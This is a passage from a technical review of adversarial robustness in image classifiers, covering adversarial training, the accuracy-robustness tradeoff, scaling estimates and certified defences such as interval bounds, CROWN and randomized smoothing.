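The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_j log(p_j / q_j), which measures how far the probabilities q for the altered image x′ are from the probabilities p for the clean one. It doesn't use the true label, so it penalizes only differences between the network's outputs for the two images.

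Suppose an attack swaps the cat and dog logits of the first section's cat picture, which has a clean loss of 0.41. The probabilities for cat, dog and truck change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, which gives a divergence of 0.42. With β = 5, the total loss is 0.41 + 5 × 0.42 = 2.51, most of which comes from the disagreement between the clean and adversarial predictions.

The factor β sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. In Zhang's experiments on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%. A higher β does not always improve robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6 for a vision transformer, and accuracy fell both on clean images, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and under AutoAttack,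 from 71.31% to 70.69%.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 training configurations for pretrained networks and found that TRADES worked better overall than plain training on adversarial images, especially for larger networks. However, *Auto-ART* (2026) cites later work showing that TRADES can mask gradients at some settings, so a TRADES network needs the same careful testing as any other.

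### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2018) argued that the loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed a simple problem with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is random, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, because its mean is 0.03y and its standard deviation is 0.01. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses the average to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 is far too small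 to turn 1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict applies to every classifier. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). When p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The proof applies to their invented data, in which no feature is both strong and always right, and may not carry over to photographs. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes and found that even the closest pairs were more than 0.2 apart, over six times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images can therefore exist, but current training methods may fail to find one that also works on new images.

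In practice, robust networks are less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinarily trained networks. For 90 of the models, he found a published clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture.

| Images and training budget | Exact matches | Mean difference in clean accuracy |
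|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

The real loss of accuracy is probably larger. Many of the robust networks trained on millions of extra images, while the ordinary ones mostly used older and simpler recipes. Two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts by 0.4 points each, but neither case is convincing. The CIFAR-10 model had no ordinary counterpart with the same architecture, so Bunzel compared it with a related one. The ImageNet baselines used their original training recipes, and newer recipes add several points to the same network's accuracy.

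Two other methods are better examples of gaining robustness without losing accuracy on clean data. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step training lowered the error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and training on HotFlip's character swaps made a news classifier slightly more accurate on clean text. In both cases the altered inputs apparently helped in the same way as other varied training data, but neither network became robust to strong attacks.

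In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to a convolutional network that rates how visible a small insert is in CT scans of a plastic test object and marks its position. Hospitals could use such ratings to choose the lowest adequate radiation dose. After adversarial training, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the ratings fell from 52% to 7%, and a combined measure of detection and localisation did not change significantly.

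The unchanged performance is the more reliable of those two findings. The Carlini–Wagner attack does not limit the size of its perturbations, so it should fool an undefended network almost every time. A success rate of 52% suggests that the attack did not work properly, perhaps because Balli and colleagues had to derive artificial logits from a network with a single output. Their only other attack was the fast gradient sign method, which can badly overstate robustness.

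Some researchers try to improve clean and adversarial accuracy together, so they need a way to score the two combined. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine others on CIFAR-100 by averaging clean and AutoAttack accuracy. One of the nine, SOVR, has 52.1% clean accuracy and 24.3% AutoAttack accuracy, an average of 38.2%. An ordinary network of similar design with 72.9% clean accuracy and no robustness would average 36.5%. The harmonic mean, which the paper also gives, is a better measure because it is 33.1% for SOVR and would be zero for the ordinary network.

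### Robust overfitting and generated images

In 2020 Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter found that long adversarial training makes networks less accurate on new images, which ordinary training usually doesn't. Robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after they first lowered the learning rate, then fell by several points, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak worked as well as almost all the improvements others had proposed since 2017, including TRADES.

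Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training because the network has to classify every altered version of an image within the budget correctly, not just the original. A large network can memorise the answers for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images without learning to resist changes to new ones. More images make memorising harder, and diffusion models can supply them already labelled, because they generate each image from a class name.

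Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while training a vision transformer for CIFAR-10. They drew these images from a set of 50 million.

| Generated share | Clean accuracy | Under 40-step PGD |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training without any of the real photographs lowered the score by only 0.2 points. This is surprising, because the generator was trained on the same 50,000 photographs and could add no new facts about cats or trucks. It presumably helps by filling the gaps between known images with plausible ones.

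Researchers disagree about how much the quality of generated images matters. Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks did better when the images were statistically closer to real photographs. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the main factor, since generated images are also easier to classify. In their tests, a network trained with generated images kept 99% of its clean accuracy with its features reduced to 11 directions, compared with 14 for a network trained without generated images.

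Huang and colleagues also use the internal features that the generator, a diffusion model, computes as it removes noise from a picture. They add a term to the training loss that shrinks as the classifier's features for an adversarial image get closer to the diffusion model's features for the original. On a WideResNet trained without generated images, this raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and AutoAttack accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. The diffusion model is needed only during training, so the finished classifier is no slower.

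### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much more robustness larger networks and more data could bring. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, nearly always showing each image only once. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. The researchers then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. For a network with N parameters and D images of perfect quality, it is

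L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

They fitted the basic formula to 40 runs with their best generator, then used three other settings to work out how image quality changes the last two terms. The resulting formula also predicted the losses for two settings they had left out.

The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the data grow. Halving both requires a network about 18 times as large and about 20 times as many images, which takes more than 350 times the computation. The 0.48 is constant. A straight line fitted to the same networks gives accuracy as roughly 1.26 − 0.75L, where L is the loss, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

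That ceiling is for images indistinguishable from real ones. With the best generators in the study, the constant rises to about 0.56 and the ceiling drops to about 84%. A second formula, which describes all the runs, gives a constant of 0.52 and a ceiling of about 87% for perfect images. Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty, because even the largest run in the fit had a predicted loss of about 0.73, well above these constants. The ceiling could easily be several points off.

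The predictions worked well for short extrapolations. The previous records were 70.69% for an ordinary WideResNet with 267 million parameters and 71.07% for a modified one. The formula predicted that a smaller network trained on more data would do better than the ordinary one with the same training computation, and a WideResNet with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%. A larger run of about 10²¹ operations reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

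In their most quoted prediction, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images, which they put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is some 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024, and about a billion times the computation of their record run. Their fitted formula implies that the best use of this computation would be to train a network of roughly 3 trillion parameters on more than 40 trillion images. The fit can't support such figures in detail, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, reaching human accuracy through larger runs of the same kind would still be prohibitively expensive.

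*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success falls with the logarithm of model size. Most of its attacks had no norm budget, however, so the result provides little evidence about the CIFAR-10 ceiling.

### Current scores and the comparison with transformers

MeanSparse, a method that Sajjad Amini and colleagues published in 2024, has the highest scores in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they took Bartoldson's finished network and added an operation that replaces values close to a feature map's average with that average. The operation's derivative is zero for every value it replaces, so AutoAttack may slightly overstate the gain. The CIFAR-10 record has risen by less than two points since Bartoldson's run.

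| Network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| WRN-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/2 with diffusion features | 85 million | 95.1% | 72.0% |
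| Larger transformer, ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Wu and colleagues trained the first ViT-B/2 and the ViT-L/2, and Huang and colleagues trained the version with diffusion features. The "/2" means the transformer cuts the image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels.

Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers beat WideResNets. Their closest comparison is between ViT-B/2 and WRN-70-16, both trained for 2,000 epochs on 50 million generated images from the same source. The transformer scored 0.6 points higher with a third of the parameters. But WRN-70-16 was too large for its training budget according to Bartoldson's formula, and the better proportioned WRN-82-8 matches the transformer at about the same size. That comparison isn't exact either, because WRN-82-8 trained on somewhat better generated images. ViT-L/2's lead comes largely from longer training, since it scored 72.2% after 2,000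 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000.

On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16 with the same methods, starting from Meta's DINOv3 models. They trained both networks only against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. The last two columns give accuracy under ℓ2 changes of length 2.

| Training | ConvNeXt, ℓ∞ | ViT, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt, ℓ2 | ViT, ℓ2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 49.4% | 51.6% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
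| With diffusion features | 51.8% | 53.0% | 44.7% | 55.4% |
| With generated images | 54.3% | 54.9% | 43.5% | 50.8% |
| With both | 56.4% | 55.5% | 47.6% | 55.8% |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, the transformer leads in three rows, and the convolutional network leads in the row with the best results. They differ by at most 2.2 points, while generated images alone raise ConvNeXt's score by 4.9 points.

Larger gaps in robustness between convolutional networks and transformers usually have causes other than architecture. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack accuracies at 4/255 for four networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The convolutional ResNet-101 scores 42.2% and the transformer ViT-B/16 scores 49.7%, but the ResNet has half as many parameters and was trained for less time. Between two networks with about 197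 million parameters each and similar training, the convolutional ConvNeXt-L scores 60.1% and the transformer Swin-L scores 62.3%, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of 1,000 images.

These results agree with older comparisons. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Bai and colleagues found in 2021 that transformers are not inherently more robust than convolutional networks when both are trained in the same way. Robustness to the attack used in training therefore depends less on the choice between convolution and attention than on the training recipe, the data and the size of the network.

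### Norms and budgets the network did not train for

An adversarially trained network also resists smaller budgets in the same norm, because training already covers every change they allow. The WRN-70-16 in the CIFAR-10 table, trained at 8/255, keeps 89.7% accuracy at 2/255. Protection can fail at larger budgets. In Balli and colleagues' tests, one sign step almost never fooled the adversarially trained CT network at budgets up to about 0.01, but succeeded about 60% of the time at 0.1.

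Protection also weakens when the attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by half the brightness range, far more than the 8 levels allowed in ℓ∞ training. Under attacks with this ℓ2 budget, WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ changes has 69.8% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the same architecture trained against ℓ2 changes. For ViT-B/2, the figures are 72.0% and 85.4%.

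The ImageNet networks differ more, with the transformer leading ConvNeXt by 7 to 13 points under ℓ2 attack, although the two are close under ℓ∞. But *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested 40 pretrained networks with three norms and with ordinary disturbances such as blur and snow, and found that convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled collections often did best, including on changes they had not trained for. That study adapted networks of at most 90 million parameters to six tasks with little training data, whereas Huang and colleagues used all of ImageNet and a different form of pretraining. Neither result settles which design is more robust to unfamiliar attacks.

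In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained networks against several norms at once and found that these networks were less robust to each kind of change than networks trained against that kind alone.

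## Defences with a proof, 2017–2026

A network trained on adversarial images may still have weaknesses that PGD misses. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation limit, ε = 0.1, found a version that the network classified as a two.

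A certificate rules this out for one image at a time. It is a proof that, for this network, this input x and this budget ε, no allowed change alters the answer. The logit of the predicted class c must stay above that of every other class j:

z_c(x + δ) − z_j(x + δ) > 0 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds such a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack can't be lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, because an attack can miss adversarial examples and a verifier can fail to prove that an image is robust when it is.

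### Checking every case

A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its smallest margin exactly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs, which is too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

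Their algorithm splits a ReLU into two cases only occasionally, putting off each split for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, by treating the input and output of each ReLU as two variables whose values may temporarily not match the ReLU function. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time. They used it to verify several properties of 45 fully connected networks with 300 ReLUs each, prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

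Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave the splitting to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, they describe the output h with a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces h to be zero, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal z. The solver searches a tree of switch settings and abandons a branch as soon as it can show that the branch contains no adversarial example. Convolution needs no special treatment because it is linear.

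When the perturbation budget is small, most ReLUs cannot change state, so the verifier needs no binary variable for them. One of Tjeng's MNIST networks, trained to be easy to verify, had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 could change state at ε = 0.1. Checking an image took 3.5 seconds. The same architecture trained on PGD examples had 546 such ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image.

For the first of these networks, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that none existed for the rest. PGD had found examples for 4.11%. When the same design was trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD fooled the network on 39.2% of the digits, but adversarial examples existed for 49.0%.

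*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues; undated, newest dated reference 2018) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks. The method passes an image through the convolutional and pooling layers, records the resulting features, and uses Reluplex to check the fully connected part for all features within δ of the recorded ones. For one handwritten six, no change to the features within δ = 0.2 altered the classification, but at δ = 0.3 the network could classify the image as a five.

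Xu and colleagues mainly add a way to turn such a counterexample back into an image. They approximately reverse the pooling, then solve linear constraints to find an image that would produce the required features. Training on 300 of these images raised accuracy on others of the same kind from 0% to 99.65%, but they did not test the retrained network with a different attack.

Xu's proof is weaker than Tjeng's because δ limits changes to the features, not the pixels. A guarantee for the image would also require a bound on how far a change in the pixels can move the features. Tjeng's verifier already worked from the pixels, on networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, while Xu's network has about 4,000.

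### Interval bounds

Exact checking is far too slow to repeat for every image during training. Interval bound propagation, the method Gowal and colleagues use, costs about as much as two forward passes. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have

μ_new = Wμ + b, r_new = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both limits.

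An example network has two inputs, two hidden units and the margin 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 0), the margin without an attack is 1.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Range of h₁ and of h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Interval bound on the margin | 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2 |
| True minimum | 0.6 | 0.2 |

At ε = 0.2 no attack can change the answer, but the bound is negative and so fails to certify the network. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.8, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.2, and these can't occur together. Intervals are exact in the first layer, where the inputs vary independently. From the second layer on, they don't account for the units' dependence on the same inputs, and the error can grow with every layer.

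### Linear bounds and branch and bound

CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), encloses each activation between two straight lines instead of two constants. This lets the bound keep track of shared inputs. In the example both ReLUs stay positive, so they pass their inputs on unchanged and the margin is

2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − 3x₂

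Its minimum at ε = 0.2 is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, the exact answer.

The lines become approximate when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. If the input z ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line is ¾(z + 1), which joins the two ends of the curve. Tjeng's constraints give the same line if the switch may take any value between 0 and 1. For the lower line, CROWN uses either 0 or z, whichever fits more closely, here z.

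Now let the margin be 0.2 + h − 0.5z, with h = ReLU(z). Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.2 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.3. Replacing h with its lower line, z, gives 0.2 + 0.5z, which is −0.3 at z = −1. This bound is tighter but still negative, so it doesn't prove that the margin is positive. Splitting the ReLU into two cases does. When z is positive, h = z and the margin is 0.2 + 0.5z. When z is negative, h = 0 and the margin is 0.2 − 0.5z. Both are at least 0.2.

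Branch and bound applies this idea to whole networks. It computes linear bounds first. If they fail, it splits a ReLU into two cases and repeats the procedure on each. Given enough time, it is exact. A verifier of this type, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

Without splitting, the bounds are weak on networks not trained for them. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

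### Training for the bounds

Gowal and colleagues therefore put the interval bound into the training loss:

κ · L(z, y) + (1 − κ) · L(ẑ, y)

The logits ẑ are the worst case that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Training begins as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then gradually lowers κ to ½ and raises ε. The network adapts until the crude bounds become fairly tight.

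This gave a certified accuracy of 97.8% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, it was 6.1% at 1/255. Progress at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, has been slow. In 2023 Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reached about 35%, while the best uncertified robust accuracy is now about 75%.

Provable defences lower accuracy on clean images. De Palma's network classified about 53% of them correctly, and an earlier ResNet, trained with linear bounds for the same perturbation budget, classified 27.1%. Tjeng's exact verifier put the ResNet's true robust accuracy between 22.4% and 22.7%, so its low proven accuracy was not due to a loose proof. Training for tight bounds tends to suppress weights, and many of the ResNet's filters had become entirely zero.

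The networks also remain small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer convolutional network, and its hardest test is TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far an attacker must move the image to change the vote. If the network f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B, the vote can't change within the ℓ2 radius

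R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it equals 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R = (0.5/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof for two classes looks for the worst possible f:

1. An attacker who changes x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that is known about f is that it gives class A for at least 90% of the original cloud.
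2. The worst f gives class A where noisy copies are likely around x but unlikely around x + δ, as *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) explains. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests.
3. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of these two likelihoods depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
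4. After the shift, this f gives class A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. That exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.64.

After a shift of 0.3, for example, a probability of 90% is still at least 75%. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size. No larger radius can be proved from these two probabilities alone, because the vote of the worst f in the proof changes just outside this one.

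Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They guess the top class from 100 noisy copies of the input, then use 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Even if the network puts all 100,000 copies in the guessed class, the lower limit is only 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

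Smoothing produced the first certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs. Using a ResNet-50 as the base network, Cohen and colleagues reached certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3 on a sample of 500 images. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, and clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Their summary table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2, but the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is about 1.9, so the 19% figure probably comes from σ = 1.

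These radii are small when spread over a whole photograph. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388. A radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees only 0.64 / 388 = 0.0017 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 0.4 of a grey level. The noise typically has a length of 0.5 × 388 = 194, about 300 times the radius.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. A vote over 100 copies of the image gave a prediction without a certificate in 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also cause abstentions, even inside the certified radius.

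*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) offers a quicker way to compute the certificates and tests it on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi and a more powerful Jetson. Certified accuracy was one to three points higher on the Raspberry Pi at every ℓ1 radius (a limit on the sum of all the changes) listed for CIFAR-10. Hardware alone shouldn't affect a certificate, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

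### Removing the noise first

Smoothing needs a base network that can recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues instead took a diffusion model, which is already trained to remove Gaussian noise, put it in front of an ordinary classifier, and applied a single denoising step to each noisy copy. The theorem holds for any f, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f, which gives this defence a proof that DiffPure lacks. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 71% at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1.

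A diffusion model can also serve as the classifier. Huang and colleagues describe how it denoises the image once for each class and chooses the class with the closest reconstruction. In 2024 Huanran Chen and colleagues combined this method with smoothing and reported certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 above 80% at radius 0.25 and above 70% at 0.5. The computation grows with the number of classes, which makes the method impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

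*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion pipelines on ImageNet, but reports that those pipelines certify more images. It also claims to beat the state of the art on CIFAR-10, though it uses a benchmark from 2023, before Chen's result.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

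A network has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K·d. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains how this turns the margin m, the top logit's lead over the runner-up, into a certificate. In the ℓ2 norm the margin falls fastest when one logit drops and the other rises by the same amount, so the certified radius is

R = m / (√2 · K)

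Certifying an input from an upper bound K on the network's Lipschitz constant takes one forward pass and no sampling. The problem is finding a K that isn't far too large. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but the product for AlexNet was about 790,000, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009.

Designers therefore build networks from orthogonal layers, which preserve distances exactly. The product is then 1, and the bound stays tight through any number of layers. But Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, 1 or −1, assuming a stride of 1 and edges that wrap around. Such a kernel only shifts the picture. The edge detector from the first section does not preserve distances, because it turns every evenly lit image into zeros.

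BRONet, which Bo-Han Lai and colleagues published in 2025, uses Fourier transforms to make its convolutions orthogonal across many channels at once. LipNeXt replaces learned spatial kernels with one-pixel shifts of some channels in each direction, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. This is easier to compute, so Hu and colleagues could train networks with up to two billion parameters.

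### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents HyCAS, which uses random noise. The table compares it with the two Lipschitz networks. All budgets are ℓ2 distances, measured on pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Images | Budget | Network | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | BRONet | 78.3% |
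| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | LipNeXt | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | BRONet | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | LipNeXt | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | HyCAS | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | BRONet | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | LipNeXt | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | HyCAS | 32.7% |

LipNeXt's lead over BRONet comes largely from its size. The CIFAR-10 version in the table has 512 million parameters, while BRONet has 68 million. When both have about 65 million and train without generated images, LipNeXt scores 71.2% and BRONet 70.6% at the smallest budget. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 points at a budget of 0.14, but BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of their two-billion-parameter network, which was trained without such images.

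A budget of 0.14 is also very small for a photograph. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.32 to fool an undefended Inception v3, so these certificates do not cover many ordinary adversarial examples.

HyCAS beats the methods its designers compare it with, but not the diffusion denoiser of 2022, which reached a certified accuracy of about 49% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 38% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. Its results also include 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2 with σ = 0.25. Cohen's procedure can't certify a radius above about 0.95 at that noise level, so HyCAS must rely on a different certificate, and its figures deserve an independent check.

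Smoothing thus leads on ImageNet at larger perturbation budgets, but it takes much more computation. Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. On 10,000 images, it would allow about ten false certificates on average. Reducing the risk takes more noisy copies per image.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a wrong answer can be stable too. Certified accuracy excludes stable wrong answers because the test images have labels. When a new image has no label, a user can't determine from the certificate whether the classification is right.

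A proof also covers only the kind of change it specifies. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, which is outside the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) therefore develops a separate proof for attacks on a few pixels. Checking every possible change to three pixels took between 0.5 and 158 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a small convolutional network, and the checks for some images on other networks timed out.

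Stickers need a separate method. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) builds on a defence that shows the network one vertical band of the image at a time, each 19 pixels wide, and counts each classification as a vote. On a 224-pixel-wide image with 224 band positions, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. Each changed vote can reduce the top class's lead by at most two, so if that class leads by more than 100 votes, no patch up to that width can change the result. The guarantee holds for a patch of any colours, but it doesn't cover changes in camera angle or lighting.

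Most robustness proofs assume that the network computes with exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited these rounding errors to construct adversarial images for networks that had been certified robust by an exact verifier.

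## Explanations of the weakness and comparisons with people, 2014–2026

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. Their explanations often address different parts of the problem: how small changes add up inside a network, what the network has learned from its data, or what it would need in order to learn something better.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so tiny changes to the input should add up much as they do in a linear classifier. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task learn similar weights and one change pushes all their scores in the same direction. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), the argument also explains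 why shallow radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, resist attacks better.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation by finding where a network switches from one linear piece to another between an image and its adversarial version. The two images lay in different pieces, and the network switched more often in the attack's direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That conclusion goes too far, because the number of switches doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one. A network can switch many times and still be nearly linear if the changes are slight.

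A better objection to the linear explanation is that repeated attacks succeed more often than single-step ones. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also raise it in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If a network were linear within the perturbation budget, a single sign step would be the best ℓ∞ attack. Yet PGD, which takes repeated steps, fooled Madry's ordinary CIFAR-10 network far more often than one step did. Adversarial training can also make networks more linear, so excess linearity can't be the only difference between fragile and robust networks. Linearity explains how many small changes can add up, but not why networks learn such steep slopes.

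### Spheres in 500 dimensions

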